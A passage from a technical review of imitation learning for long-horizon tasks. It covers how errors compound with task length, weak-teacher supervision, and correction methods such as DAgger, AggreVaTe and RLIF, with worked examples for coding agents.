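Mistakes don't have to be permanent for this to happen. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) cites an earlier example by Kääriäinen in which a model predicts a sequence one item at a time. His formula fits a chain of yes-or-no outputs where an error flips every later output until another error flips them back. With a 1% chance of error at each step, the model gets an average of about 0.5 outputs wrong in a sequence of 10 and about 29 in a sequence of 100.

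An appendix to *Off-Policy Evaluation via Off-Policy Classification* (2019) adapts Ross and Bagnell's proof to tasks that either succeed or fail, and shows that the extra failure rate is at most e·H. Bug fixing is such a task, since only the final patch counts. This is the same decline in different units, because losing e·H² steps out of H means losing a share of e·H. Linear growth can still be severe. In the earlier example with independent errors, the ceiling model was wrong on only 1% of steps but failed about 40% of 50-step tasks.

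Ross and Bagnell also constructed a problem, described in *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning* (Brantley, Sun and Henaff, 2020), in which the loss reaches e·H². An agent starts in state s₀. One action takes it to s₁ and the other to s₂, where it stays for the rest of the attempt. The teacher always goes to s₁, so its trajectories never include s₂. A student might choose wrongly at the start with probability e·H, then always act correctly in s₁ and always wrongly in s₂. The start is one of the H steps in the teacher's trajectory, so the student's error rate on the teacher's states is e. But when the student starts wrongly, it gets all H steps wrong, so its average loss is e·H².

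With e = 0.01 and 10 steps, this student gets the first step wrong in 10% of attempts and loses one step on average. With 100 steps, it gets the first step wrong every time and loses all 100, although it agrees with its teacher on 99% of the states the teacher visits.

Rajaraman and colleagues point out that behaviour cloning would solve this example perfectly after a single trajectory, which shows the right first action. The example therefore proves that a student with a low error rate can fail badly, but not that cloning produces such a student. They go on to prove that, for any imitation method, there is some problem where the loss is at least proportional to S·H²/n, with S the number of states and n the number of trajectories. In states missing from the data, the student has no information about what its teacher would do or where each action leads, so it can only guess. The theorem treats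 states as unrelated to one another and allows a reward at every step. A language model can apply what it learned in one state to a similar one, so its prospects are better than in this worst case.

*An Invitation to Imitation*, a chapter of the textbook *Modern Adaptive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, describes a student that learned to steer in a driving game from screenshots and steering angles recorded while a human teacher drove. Its error on held-out screenshots was close to its training error, so the usual check showed no overfitting. The car still left the road three or four times per lap, and no amount of extra data from the teacher fixed this. Small steering errors took the car toward the edge of the road, where the teacher had rarely driven.

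The chapter also notes that the H in the bound should be how long one mistake can keep causing others. For a coding agent, this may be much shorter than the whole task. If tests expose every bad edit and the student always recovers within five steps, a student with a 1% error rate loses at most about five steps out of 100 instead of 37. The fading view therefore applies most strongly to mistakes that stay hidden, such as a misreading of the bug report that no test reveals.

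### States without weak labels

In the classical argument the teacher is always right, so every departure from its actions is a mistake. When the teacher is weak, some departures are improvements, and the student needs them to beat the teacher. But a good departure also takes the student away from the labelled states. If the teacher always opens the wrong file for a certain kind of bug, none of its trajectories shows what to do after opening the right one.

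These unlabelled states soon make up most of a long attempt. If the student departs from its teacher on 5% of steps, the share of its steps that come after the first departure is about 20% in a 10-step task, 63% in a 50-step task and 90% in a 200-step task. The student may return to a familiar part of the project, but never to exactly the same state, because its state includes the history of the attempt. Testing the student on held-out steps from the teacher's trajectories does not directly measure its accuracy in any of these states.

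Extending the earlier example with independent errors shows how a gain could turn into a loss. The teacher is again right on 95% of steps and the student on 97%, and a single wrong step still ruins the attempt. Suppose both are right on 94% of steps, only the student is right on 3%, only the teacher is right on 1%, and both are wrong on 2%. Once the student makes a correct move that its teacher would have missed, it spends the rest of the attempt in unlabelled states. The table compares a student that stays 97% accurate in those states with one whose accuracy drops to 90%.

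| Steps (H) | Teacher succeeds | Student succeeds (97% accurate in unlabelled states) | Student succeeds (90% accurate in unlabelled states) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.599 | 0.737 | 0.681 |
| 50 | 0.077 | 0.218 | 0.075 |
| 100 | 0.006 | 0.048 | 0.004 |

These two students would get the same results on any test that uses the teacher's states. At 100 steps, one succeeds eight times as often as its teacher, while the other does worse than its teacher, having fallen behind at just under 50 steps. In this model, a student keeps its lead in very long tasks only if its accuracy in unlabelled states is higher than the teacher's 95%.

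Supporters of the fading view think weak training improved the student only where there were labels, so they expect a large drop. Supporters of the carry-over view expect little or no drop, because they think the student relies on its own knowledge in every state. Measuring PGR on single predictions can't show which view is right, because those test examples come from the same source as the training examples.

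Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, identified when more data from the teacher is enough. If the student can represent its teacher's policy exactly, enough data removes the errors and plain behaviour cloning works. Otherwise, the outcome depends on which states the teacher visits. Suppose the student reaches no state more than C times as often as its teacher does, and no single mistake adds more than a fixed amount to the loss. The loss then grows linearly with H, multiplied by C. But if the student reaches states that its teacher never visits, quadratic growth is unavoidable in the worst case without further help from the teacher.

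They also found that the simulated benchmarks popular in imitation learning are realizable and fairly simple, and that plain behaviour cloning does very well on them. Good results on these benchmarks are therefore weak evidence about harder cases. The same is true of the walking experiment by Foster and colleagues, which was also realizable.

If some of its repairs work, a weak teacher can teach a student more about recovering from mistakes than a flawless one can, because its trajectories contain more failed tests, error messages and attempts at repair. But the trajectories can't show what to do after a correct move that the teacher never makes.

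Brantley and colleagues proposed a way to keep a student out of unlabelled states without asking more of its teacher. They train several policies on the same trajectories and penalize the student for reaching states where those policies disagree, which tend to be states the teacher never visited. In Ross and Bagnell's three-state problem, the student's regret stayed almost constant in tasks of up to 500 steps, whereas ordinary cloning did very badly in some of the 500 trials. With a weak teacher, however, the penalty could be counterproductive, because it would also discourage the student from entering the states that its own better choices lead to.

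For robots, errors can compound faster than quadratically. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) constructs control problems in which an early error can grow by a factor of 17/16 at every step until it reaches a threshold. Over 100 steps, that would multiply the error by about 430. Language models choose from a finite set of tokens, so this result doesn't apply to them directly.

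### When the student cannot copy its teacher

The guarantee from Foster and colleagues that regret need not grow with length assumes that the student can represent its teacher's policy exactly. Charikar and colleagues, however, attribute the student's gain over its teacher to its inability to copy some of the teacher's errors. Such a student is misspecified, meaning that its model class doesn't contain the teacher's policy. The guarantee therefore doesn't apply to a student that improves on its teacher in this way.

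Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, studied how much damage misspecification does. They compare the trained student with the best available model, which is the one in the student's class whose trajectories are most like the teacher's. They measure the difference between two models by the squared Hellinger distance, D², between their probabilities for whole trajectories. If D² is 0, the models behave identically, and in general their success rates differ by at most D. The guarantee they look for has this form:

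D²(student, teacher) ≤ C · D²(best available model, teacher) + statistical error

The statistical error vanishes as the number of trajectories grows, but the approximation factor C remains. For next-token prediction with the logarithmic loss, Rohatgi and colleagues prove that C is at most about H·log W, where W is a limit on how many times more likely an action can be under the teacher than under any model in the student's class. The basic bound also divides by the allowed probability of failure, but training several students on separate parts of the data and choosing among them removes that term. They also construct problems where C does grow with H, so the growth isn't due to a weakness in the proof.

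Suppose the best available model has a D of 0.01, so its success rate is within one percentage point of the teacher's. If we ignore constants and log W, the trained student's success rate is guaranteed to be within about 3 percentage points of the teacher's in a 10-step task and within about 10 in a 100-step task. The guarantee weakens with the square root of H because success rates depend on D rather than D².

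The growth occurs because logarithmic loss adds up over the steps of a trajectory. Suppose a weak teacher gets stuck in one attempt out of 1,000 and repeats useless commands until the end. A competent model gives each of these commands a probability of 0.01, while a sloppier one gives it 0.5. Suppose also that no model in the student's class is both competent on ordinary attempts and able to predict the stuck ones. Each useless command then adds ln 50, or about 3.9, more to the competent model's loss than to the sloppy one's. Averaged over all attempts, the difference is 0.04 in 10-step tasks and 0.39 in 100-step tasks. Training would therefore select the sloppy model even if it gave each ordinary attempt almost 4% less probability in the short tasks, or 32% less in the long ones. A teacher's rare failures can therefore worsen the student's behaviour in ordinary attempts, and the effect can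 grow with task length.

A better loss function can help only to a limited extent. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that, for some problems, every method that minimizes a sum of per-step losses has an approximation factor of at least a constant times H, even with unlimited data. The proof has limited implications for language models because it uses a class of policies with separate parameters for each step, and because its best available model has a D² of only 2⁻ᴴ. At 100 steps, that number is still negligible when multiplied by 100. The result shows that no method of this kind can avoid this factor on every problem, but it doesn't predict large losses for real agents.

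The dependence on length disappears with unlimited computation. Rohatgi and colleagues use a statistical method called the ρ-estimator, which compares each candidate policy with every rival. For each recorded trajectory, it takes the ratio of the probabilities that the two policies assign to the whole sequence of actions, then converts that ratio into a score between −1 and 1. A single unusual trajectory therefore can't outweigh many ordinary ones, and C stays constant at any length. So the teacher's trajectories contain enough information to keep C from growing, without any interaction.

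Extracting that information is hard because a class as large as a neural network's has too many pairs of policies to compare. Rohatgi and colleagues prove, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that no efficient algorithm achieves a constant factor even for a simple class of linear models. Their proof does not rule out a factor that grows more slowly than H, such as the square root of H. For linear models that choose between two tokens, they reduce the factor to about H/K by learning blocks of K steps together, but the computation rises steeply with K.

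These theorems measure how far the student is from its teacher, and they were partly motivated by the case of a powerful teacher with a weaker student. Under weak supervision, some distance is desirable. The theorems still matter if the best available model is the ceiling model, which behaves like the teacher except where the teacher errs. If training does not find that model and the student ends up √H times as far from the teacher as the ceiling model is, then in any task of more than four steps the student is further from the ceiling model than the teacher is. Some of the extra differences could be harmless or even useful, but the weak labels don't help make them so.

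In Wu and Sahai's model, the student fits every weak label and still beats its teacher on new inputs, so the results on misspecification don't apply to it. For students that can't avoid some mistakes, *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) argues that trajectories from the teacher are not enough, and that the student has to act in the environment to find out which of its mistakes do serious harm.

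### Mistakes in a model's own history

In the running-total experiment by Sinha and colleagues, errors in the history led to more errors. This matches the classical argument, in which a student's first mistake leads to others. Larger models were no less affected, so a strong student's size may not protect it.

Spencer and colleagues describe a similar pattern in self-driving cars. In recordings of human drivers, the previous action predicts the next one almost perfectly, because a driver who is braking usually keeps braking. The student learns to repeat its last action, so if it brakes by mistake, it keeps braking. A coding agent could learn a similar habit from a weak teacher. If failed commands in the teacher's trajectories usually come in runs, the student may learn to follow one failed command with another.

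This evidence supports the claim that errors compound, but not necessarily that the gain fades, because the teacher's errors compound too. The teacher makes more mistakes to begin with, so its history fills with errors sooner and its accuracy may fall faster. The student's lead would then grow with task length. The gain fades only if something harms the student more than the teacher. A lack of labels in the states that only the student reaches might do this.

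Models that reason at length before answering are an important exception, since Sinha and colleagues found that errors in the history did not make them less accurate. This may be because such a model can work out each answer afresh instead of continuing the pattern in its history. Training may also contribute, since developers usually train reasoning models by reinforcement learning to reach correct results, not just to predict plausible text. A strong student might already have this resistance from earlier training. But Sinha and colleagues did not fine-tune their models on a weak teacher's trajectories, so their experiment did not test whether the resistance survives weak supervision. A student that learns to imitate a teacher's short, unexplained actions could stop checking its work.

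*On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, isolates the effect of length on training. Its tasks had identical decision rules and differed only in how many actions the agent needed to succeed. Greater length alone made training severely unstable. The study attributes this to exploration, because the agent has trouble finding a complete solution by trial and error, and to credit assignment, because a final success or failure doesn't reveal which of many actions was responsible.

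Both causes arise when an agent learns from the outcomes of its own attempts. In behaviour cloning, every recorded step has its own label, so the student doesn't have to discover a solution or work out which steps led to success. The study shows that length can be an obstacle even when the decisions are no harder, but this obstacle differs from the one Ross and Bagnell described.

The remedy was to reduce the number of decisions by bundling several actions into one or dividing the goal into subgoals. Both methods made training more stable and improved performance on Sudoku, the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour and web navigation. Fewer decisions would also give errors less chance to compound. If bundling turns a 100-step task into 20 decisions and the error rate stays at 1% per decision, the expected loss in the worst-case calculation falls from 37% of the task to 10%. But the bundled decisions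 may be harder to get right, which would cancel some of the benefit.

### Learning long tasks from short ones

The same study also contains evidence against the view that the gains fade. Agents trained on shorter versions of a task could often handle longer versions without further training. If a student can learn a skill on short tasks, where its teacher's supervision is most reliable, it might not need many long trajectories from that teacher.

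Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) developed this idea for mathematics in *h1*. They joined short school problems into chains, so that each answer became an input to the next problem. They trained models on these chains by reinforcement learning, rewarding only the final answer and lengthening the chains as the models improved. The training also helped on problems outside the chains, including competition mathematics, where accuracy rose up to about twofold. So a model can improve at long reasoning even when the original training problems are all short.

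This is a strong reply to the claim that performance must collapse with length, but it doesn't show that weak supervision is enough. The rewards came from correct final answers, which the researchers could calculate for any chain because they knew the answer to each short problem. If a weak teacher supplied the answers instead, its errors would compound. If each error carried through to the end, a teacher with 95% accuracy on single problems would do as badly on long chains as the weak teacher in the earlier example did on long tasks.

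## The view that interactive correction restores the gains

The fading view assumes that the student must act in states where it never received a label. If that is the problem, the teacher can let the student act, see which states it reaches, and label those too. This works well when the teacher is competent. Most of the theory and experiments assume a competent teacher, which weak supervision doesn't provide.

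### Labelling the states the student reaches

Ross and colleagues introduced the standard method, DAgger (dataset aggregation), in 2011. The first student trains on the teacher's trajectories, as in behaviour cloning, and then attempts the task. For each state the student reached, the teacher names the action it would have taken. A new student trains on these examples and all the earlier ones, and the cycle repeats. At the end, the developer keeps the student that does best in validation.

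Suppose the bug-fixing student edits the wrong file at turn 6. Under DAgger, the teacher labels the damaged project at turn 7 with the correct action, "undo the edit". The student still takes its own action, and the teacher labels the resulting state too.

Keeping the old examples means each new student has to do well in the states all its predecessors reached. Ross and colleagues prove that after enough rounds, at least one student has a low error rate in the states it reaches itself, provided some policy in its class fits the combined data well. Behaviour cloning doesn't guarantee this. The number of rounds has to grow roughly in proportion to the horizon, and the proof requires a strongly convex loss, a condition deep networks don't meet.

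They tested DAgger on a racing game. As in the driving game described earlier, a cloned student didn't improve with more data from the human teacher. The DAgger student almost never fell off the track after five rounds of one lap each, and after 15 it never fell. In a Super Mario game, the cloned student often got stuck against obstacles because its teacher always jumped well before reaching them and so never showed how to get free. DAgger students learned to free themselves and travelled about 3,000 units per stage, out of roughly 4,250.

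The gain was smaller in handwriting recognition, where the student reads a word letter by letter and uses each guess to help predict the next. DAgger raised accuracy from 83.6% to 85.5%. A wrong letter has little influence on later ones, so DAgger had fewer compounding errors to prevent.

### What a single mistake costs

DAgger's benefit depends on recoverability, which Foster and colleagues define with a number μ. Take any state and any action, and let the teacher finish the attempt from there. Then compare the result with what the teacher would have achieved by choosing the first action itself. The largest possible loss is μ, so a small μ means that mistakes are easy to recover from. Leaving out a constant for the training rounds, DAgger's guarantee is:

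student's total cost ≤ teacher's total cost + μ·H·e

Here e is the rate at which the student disagrees with its teacher in states the student reaches, whereas in the quadratic bound for cloning, e·H², it was the rate in states the teacher reaches.

To prove this, Ross and colleagues start with an attempt made entirely by the teacher and hand it over to the student one step at a time. First the student takes only step 1, then steps 1 and 2, and so on until it takes all H. Each handover changes a single action, after which the teacher finishes the attempt. The handover therefore adds a loss of at most μ, and only if the student disagrees with the teacher at that step. Adding up the H handovers gives a total loss of at most μ·H·e.

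The table shows upper bounds on the number of steps lost, with an error rate of 1%, in a task where mistakes can be undone and one where they can't. The first is a project under version control with tests that expose every bad edit, so the teacher can repair any mistake within five steps. In the second, an agent reorganizes a live database without a backup, and one wrong command can destroy the data and make every remaining step worthless.

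| Steps (H) | Behaviour cloning, either task | DAgger, version control (μ = 5) | DAgger, live database (μ = H) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 50 | 25 | 2.5 | 25 |
| 100 | 100 | 5 | 100 |

In the database case, DAgger's guarantee is no better than behavior cloning's, because the teacher can label the state that follows the data loss but can't recover the data by doing so.

If only the final fix counts, μ is the largest drop in the teacher's chance of success that a single wrong edit can cause. If that drop is at most two percentage points, a student with a 1% error rate loses at most two points over 100 steps. Because μ is defined by the teacher's chance of success, recoverability depends on the teacher as well as the task. A weak teacher that can't interpret the error messages after a bad edit may fail to repair damage that a better one would repair quickly.

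Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *How to Guide Your Learner*, propose having the teacher take over before the student makes a mistake that can't be undone. The teacher intervenes only where the student's expected loss from acting exceeds a threshold p. If it intervenes in a fraction δ of states, the student's loss is at most p·H + δ·e·H². With 100 steps (H), an error rate (e) of 1%, a threshold of 0.05 and interventions in 2% of states, the bound is 7 steps instead of 100. But the teacher has to know how much loss an action will cause before the student takes it, which is hard for a weak teacher.

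Interaction may also be unnecessary if the student can represent its teacher exactly. For the same number of trajectories, and ignoring constants, the bound that Foster and colleagues proved for cloning is proportional to R, which is 1 for bug fixing, while DAgger's known bound is proportional to μ·H. If μ is 0.02 and the task takes 100 steps, μ·H is 2, so DAgger has the weaker guarantee. The theoretical case for correction is therefore strongest when the student can't copy its teacher exactly.

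### Corrections for software agents

Lauffer and colleagues adapted DAgger to bug-fixing agents. Their student begins an attempt, and at a random turn a stronger expert model takes over and finishes it. The expert receives the full history in its own format and is not told that another model took the earlier turns. In the main experiment, the expert was Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the student was Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which they had already trained on 2,000 of the expert's trajectories. They drew the switching turn uniformly at random from 0 to 30, a range that includes turns 10 to 30, where their students drifted away from the expert fastest.

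DAgger would instead have required one action from the expert in every state the student reached. Because the expert finished the attempts, the researchers could run the project's tests on the results, and they kept only attempts that passed. They trained the student only on the expert's turns, masking the student's own turns so that they served as context but not as examples to imitate. They also removed attempts in which the agent repeated an identical action three times in a row or issued 20 or more consecutive file-reading commands.

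On training bugs that Claude had solved before, the mixed attempts succeeded 62.3% of the time, compared with 36% for the student working alone. By this measure, the student's early mistakes were mostly recoverable, at least for a stronger model like the expert.

The table shows what share of the 500 real software bugs in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark the student fixed after different kinds of further training.

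| Further training of the 32B student | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 2,000 expert trajectories | 34.4% |
| 3,000 expert trajectories | 36.0% |
| 961 corrected attempts and 961 expert trajectories | 39.0% |
| 961 corrected attempts and 2,000 expert trajectories | 40.0% |
| With corrections, but without filtering out repetition | 36.4% |
| With corrections, but without masking the student's turns | 31.8% |

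The best run used about as many trajectories as the run with 3,000 from the expert alone, so its lead of four percentage points comes from the kind of data rather than the amount. Even 1,922 trajectories, half of them corrected, gave better results than 3,000 uncorrected ones. Four points is only 20 of the 500 bugs, though, and each score has a sampling error of about two points. Scores also depend on test conditions. The developers of a similar 32-billion-parameter model reported that it fixed 40.2% of the bugs, but it fixed 36.4% when Lauffer and colleagues tested it.

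If drift is the reason corrections help, later switches should help more, because by then the student has moved further from the expert's usual states. Lauffer and colleagues trained three students on equal numbers of corrected attempts, with the switch at turns 0–6, 7–15 or 16–30. The students fixed 31.0%, 32.4% and 32.6% of the bugs, respectively. The order is as expected, but the differences are within sampling error.

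GPT-5 also classified the failures. Among those where the agent never submitted a patch, it had been stuck in a loop in 50.0% of cases after training on 3,000 expert trajectories and in 53.7% after training with corrections. Corrections evidently helped the agent fix more bugs, but if they had mainly taught it to get unstuck, one would expect loops to account for a smaller share of these failures.

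Without masking, the student trained on its own turns as well as the expert's, and almost all of the improvement disappeared. Training the 32-billion-parameter student on attempts it had made entirely by itself severely reduced its performance, even though every attempt had passed the tests and the repetition filter. A 7-billion-parameter student gained little or nothing from its own successes, and masking made no difference to it.

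A passing test shows that the final patch works, but not that each step toward it was sensible. Some training bugs were so easy that an agent could repeat the same actions for many turns and still fix them. Such attempts have an outsized effect on training because they contain the same action many times. In the 32-billion-parameter experiment, the filter for repetition removed only 3.6% of attempts, yet leaving them in lowered performance by 3.6 percentage points. For the smaller student, leaving them in reduced the share of bugs fixed on SWE-bench Lite, another set from the same benchmark, from 17% to 11%, below its 13.3% before the extra training.

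Lauffer and colleagues collected each set of corrections from a fixed student, so the corrected states became less typical of those the student reached as training changed it. They note that DAgger's guarantee doesn't carry over to their method. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) keeps DAgger's repeated rounds in a version for software agents with 4 and 8 billion parameters. In each round, the student and teacher share control of a fresh batch of attempts, and the student then trains on the teacher's labels.

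### When the corrector is weaker than the student

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was better at fixing bugs than the student it corrected. When the teacher is weaker than the student, DAgger has the wrong target, because it treats every disagreement with the teacher as an error. A student that learns perfectly from the corrections ends up with the teacher's policy and success rate.

In the earlier example, the student is right on 97% of steps and the teacher on 95%. On 3% of steps only the student is right, and on 1% only the teacher is, so when exactly one of them is right, the teacher's label is wrong three times out of four. A student that learned all of the teacher's labels would fall to 95% accuracy, and its success rate on 50-step tasks would fall from 22% to 8%.

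*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) found this kind of damage in simulated robots. The students started with a small set of good demonstrations, then received corrections from supervisors of varying skill. Cloning the demonstrations alone gave scores of 44 for a walking robot and 65 for a hopping one, where 100 is a reference expert's score. Corrections from supervisors who scored about 20 and 15 on the same tasks lowered the students to near the supervisors' level, with the best of four DAgger variants reaching only 20 and 25.

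These students were small networks with no general pretraining, so they had little knowledge for weak labels to draw out. A pretrained student might do better, especially if the teacher's mistakes in unfamiliar states are scattered enough to average out. In the earlier example, a student whose accuracy drops to 90% in unlabelled states succeeds on 7.5% of 50-step tasks. Corrections that restored its accuracy to 97% would raise its success rate to 22%, even though the teacher succeeds on 8%. This is the most favourable case for weak correction. It requires both a pretrained student and a weaker corrector, a combination that neither Luo and colleagues nor Lauffer and colleagues tested.

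Interactive correction also requires the teacher to understand the states it labels. If the student has reorganized a module so that the remaining fix takes one line, a weaker teacher may not recognize the new structure and may label the state "revert the changes". It would probably repeat the mistake whenever the student did this, so more labels wouldn't average the error out. In DAgger, the teacher also has to label actions without being in control, and Liu and colleagues point out that people are likely to give poorer labels when they don't see the results of their choices.

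A reliable expert who checks part of the weak teacher's work could limit these errors. *Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance* (Brantley, Sharaf and Daumé, 2020) combines a cheap, error-prone labeller with an expensive, accurate one. The method requests a label mainly when the student's own prediction is uncertain. A second model predicts whether the two labellers would disagree, and the expert gives the label only when the model predicts disagreement. The method also sends some random cases to the expert, because the second model would otherwise get no data on the disagreements it missed. On three tasks that involve labelling words in a sentence, the student needed far fewer expert labels and was at least about as accurate as a student trained on expert labels alone. In these tasks the cheap labeller was a dictionary, a set of rules or an unsupervised method, and a wrong label had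 little effect on what came next.

Even a skilled corrector can fail to help if its choices depend on something the student can't see. In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots to attach a table leg using only the last two camera frames. One of the scripted experts paused and realigned the leg according to a hidden count. After three rounds of 40 corrections each, the robots missed fewer insertions, but those trained on this expert still kept realigning the leg without ever picking it up or inserting it. The corrections depended on the same hidden count as the original demonstrations. A language-model agent sees its whole history, so it is less exposed to this problem, but a human supervisor may still act on knowledge that appears nowhere in the project.

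### Feedback on how good each action is

A student can do better than its teacher if the teacher shows where an action leads instead of which action to take. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2014) developed this idea into a method called AggreVaTe. The student acts until a randomly chosen step, where it tries some action. The teacher then finishes the attempt, and the cost from that step on becomes the score for that action in that state. As in DAgger, the examples accumulate over many rounds. The student learns to choose the actions with the lowest expected cost, even when the teacher would have chosen differently.

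Ross and Bagnell proposed AggreVaTe because DAgger treats all disagreements with the expert as equally bad. They give the example of driving near a cliff. Once the car has gone over the edge, the expert steers straight ahead, which is easy to imitate, so a student trained only to agree with the expert might learn to drive off immediately. With AggreVaTe, the student would learn that driving off is a very bad action.

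Their proof starts from an exact equation, which can be written in terms of advantage. The advantage of an action is how much better or worse it is than the teacher's own choice in that state, if the teacher acts afterwards:

student's performance − teacher's performance = sum over all steps of the average advantage of the student's actions

The averages are over the states the student reaches. If the student always copies its teacher, every term is zero. If its departures from the teacher are better on average, the sum is positive and the student beats its teacher. Ross and Bagnell's guarantee only limits how far the student can fall below its teacher, but the equation allows improvement.

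For example, the weak teacher that is right on 95% of steps completes 7.7% of 50-step tasks. If the student takes the first step and the teacher takes the rest, they succeed 8.1% of the time when the first step is right and never when it is wrong. The right first step therefore has an advantage of 0.4 percentage points over the teacher's own 7.7%. If the student learned to choose the right action in every state, the advantage would grow with each step, reaching five points at the last. These advantages add up to 92.3 points, which is the difference between the teacher's success rate and a perfect score.

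Experiments confirm that students can beat an imperfect teacher this way. *Deeply AggreVaTeD* (2017) adapts the method to neural networks and reports that students outperformed suboptimal teachers on tasks including simulated robot control and analysing the grammar of sentences.

This kind of feedback requires many more attempts on long tasks. DAgger gets a label for every step of an attempt, but AggreVaTe gets only one score per attempt, so on a 100-step task it collects a hundredth as many examples. A weak teacher also rarely succeeds after taking over early. If it took over after the first step of the 50-step task, it would need about 12 attempts on average to succeed once, even if the student's action was right. On a 200-step task it would need about 27,000. Almost all early actions would get the same failing score, so the student would learn mostly about the last part of the task.

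The scores also reflect what the teacher can do from each state, which may be very different from what the student can do. Ross and Bagnell describe an expert that takes a short, narrow road between cliffs. A less skilled student learns to prefer that road because the expert does well on it, and then falls off. With a weak teacher, by contrast, a student that could drive the narrow road safely would learn to take the long way around, because the teacher would crash after taking over. A coding student might likewise learn to avoid a sound redesign because its teacher can't finish one.

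Ross and Bagnell also propose letting the student's current policy, rather than the teacher, finish the attempt. The scores then reflect the student's own abilities, but the method becomes a form of reinforcement learning in which the teacher at most supplies the starting states. In either version, something has to measure how well the attempt went. Tests can do that for a bug fix, but a weak teacher that judged the attempt itself would add its own errors to the scores.

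### Learning from when the supervisor intervenes

Noticing a mistake is often easier than knowing how to correct it. Luo and colleagues used this idea to develop reinforcement learning from intervention feedback (RLIF). A supervisor watches the student act and can take over at any time. The action just before a takeover receives a reward of −1, and every other action receives 0. Reinforcement learning then trains the student to avoid interventions. The supervisor's actions are also included in the training data, but the student isn't rewarded for copying them.

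They give the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A student that imitated the driver would learn to brake hard at the last moment, whereas one trained with RLIF would learn to avoid getting into that situation.

The method needs interventions to be more likely when the student has made a poor choice. In most of the simulations, the supervisor had one policy for acting and a separate value function for judging actions, so it could judge well even if it acted badly. It intervened with about 95% probability when the value function rated its own action clearly above the student's, and with about 5% probability otherwise.

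Under these conditions, the students far outperformed their supervisors. RLIF students scored 103 at walking, where their supervisor scored about 20, and 108 at hopping, where their supervisor scored about 15. On a harder task, rotating a pen with a robotic hand, the supervisor succeeded about 10% of the time, while its student succeeded 64% of the time with RLIF and 29% with the best DAgger variant. When the walking supervisor was excellent, one DAgger variant did slightly better than RLIF.

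The supervisor's judgement about when to intervene mattered a great deal. With the weak walking supervisor, the student's score fell from 103 to 67 when a mediocre value function made that decision, and to 34 when a poor one did. The score of 34 was still above the supervisor's own level of about 20, but below the 44 achieved by cloning the starting demonstrations. With random interventions, the walking student scored only 19, but the hopping student still scored 75, so part of the gain on the hopping task must have come from something other than well-timed interventions.

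The theory sets a similar limit. Luo and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the student's shortfall from the best possible policy is at most the supervisor's shortfall plus an error term that grows with the effective length of the task. They measure the supervisor's shortfall by the better of two policies, the one it acts with and the one behind its judgement. Under this guarantee, a student can surpass its supervisor's own performance, but only up to what the supervisor can recognize as good. If a reviewer regards an unfamiliar but correct edit as a mistake and stops the agent, RLIF will train the agent not to make that edit. The agent also receives no penalty for mistakes that the reviewer misses.

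Human supervision worked on two tasks with a real robot arm. Starting from five imperfect demonstrations, the robot learned to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres and succeeded in all 20 test trials after about 20 minutes of training. It also learned to unfold a cloth with a 95% success rate. Each attempt lasted at most 50 steps, or five seconds, and the operator could see immediately when the peg was going off course. But a coding agent that misreads a bug report at turn 5 may give its reviewer no reason to intervene until a test fails at turn 60. The penalty then falls on the action at turn 59, and the training algorithm has to trace the failure back through more than 50 turns.

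## Whether the student's departures from its teacher are improvements

A student can only beat its teacher by departing from it, so the dispute is over how much those departures help or hurt. The equation behind AggreVaTe gives the exact amount for any student, teacher and task. It also shows how a student can be better than its teacher on single steps and still do worse over a whole attempt.

### An exact condition for a gain

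Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved this equation, which researchers now call the performance-difference lemma. With J for a policy's average total reward and A(s, a) for the advantage of action a in state s, it reads:

J(student) − J(teacher) = Σₜ E[A(sₜ, aₜ)]

E is the average over the student's own attempts. The student beats its teacher exactly when the sum is positive.

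Ross and Bagnell prove this with the same handovers as the DAgger proof, where the student takes over the teacher's attempt one step at a time. Each handover changes the average reward by the average advantage of the student's action at that step, and the H changes add up to the difference between the two scores. The DAgger proof replaces each advantage with the worst possible loss, μ, so its result doesn't show any improvements.

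Kakade and Langford's original version covers tasks with no fixed end, where later rewards count less. *Multi-Turn Code Generation Through Single-Step Rewards* (2025) applies the sum over steps to models that write code over several turns.

Single predictions have a similar condition. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*, show that the student has a lower logarithmic loss than its teacher exactly when the following average is positive:

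average of ln(student's probability for the correct answer ÷ teacher's probability for it)

Classification accuracy is an average over a fixed set of equally weighted inputs. In a sequential task, the student's own actions determine its inputs, and how much an error matters depends on how it affects the rest of the attempt.

### Good departures that lose overall

Suppose a task has 100 steps and the teacher earns one point at each. On 3% of steps, the student finds a better action worth two points. On 0.1% of steps, it makes a harmful error that the teacher would have avoided. Otherwise it does what the teacher would do. About 30 of every 31 departures are therefore improvements.

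If the student loses only that step's point when it makes a harmful error, its average advantage over its teacher is 0.03 − 0.001 = 0.029 points per step, or 2.9 points over 100 steps.

Now suppose a harmful error ends the attempt. An error at step t costs 101 − t points, because the student loses that step's point and all later ones. The student is still going at step t with probability 0.999ᵗ⁻¹, so the total advantage is:

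Σₜ 0.999ᵗ⁻¹ · [0.03 − 0.001 · (101 − t)] = 2.86 − 4.89 = −2.03

The improvements add slightly less than 3 points because some attempts end before the student can make them. The errors subtract almost 5 points, so the student finishes about 2 points behind its teacher. The table shows the gap between them at other lengths.

| Steps (H) | Lead if an error costs one point | Lead if an error ends the attempt |
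|---|---|---|
| 10 | +0.29 | +0.24 |
| 50 | +1.45 | +0.21 |
| 100 | +2.90 | −2.03 |
| 200 | +5.80 | −13.39 |

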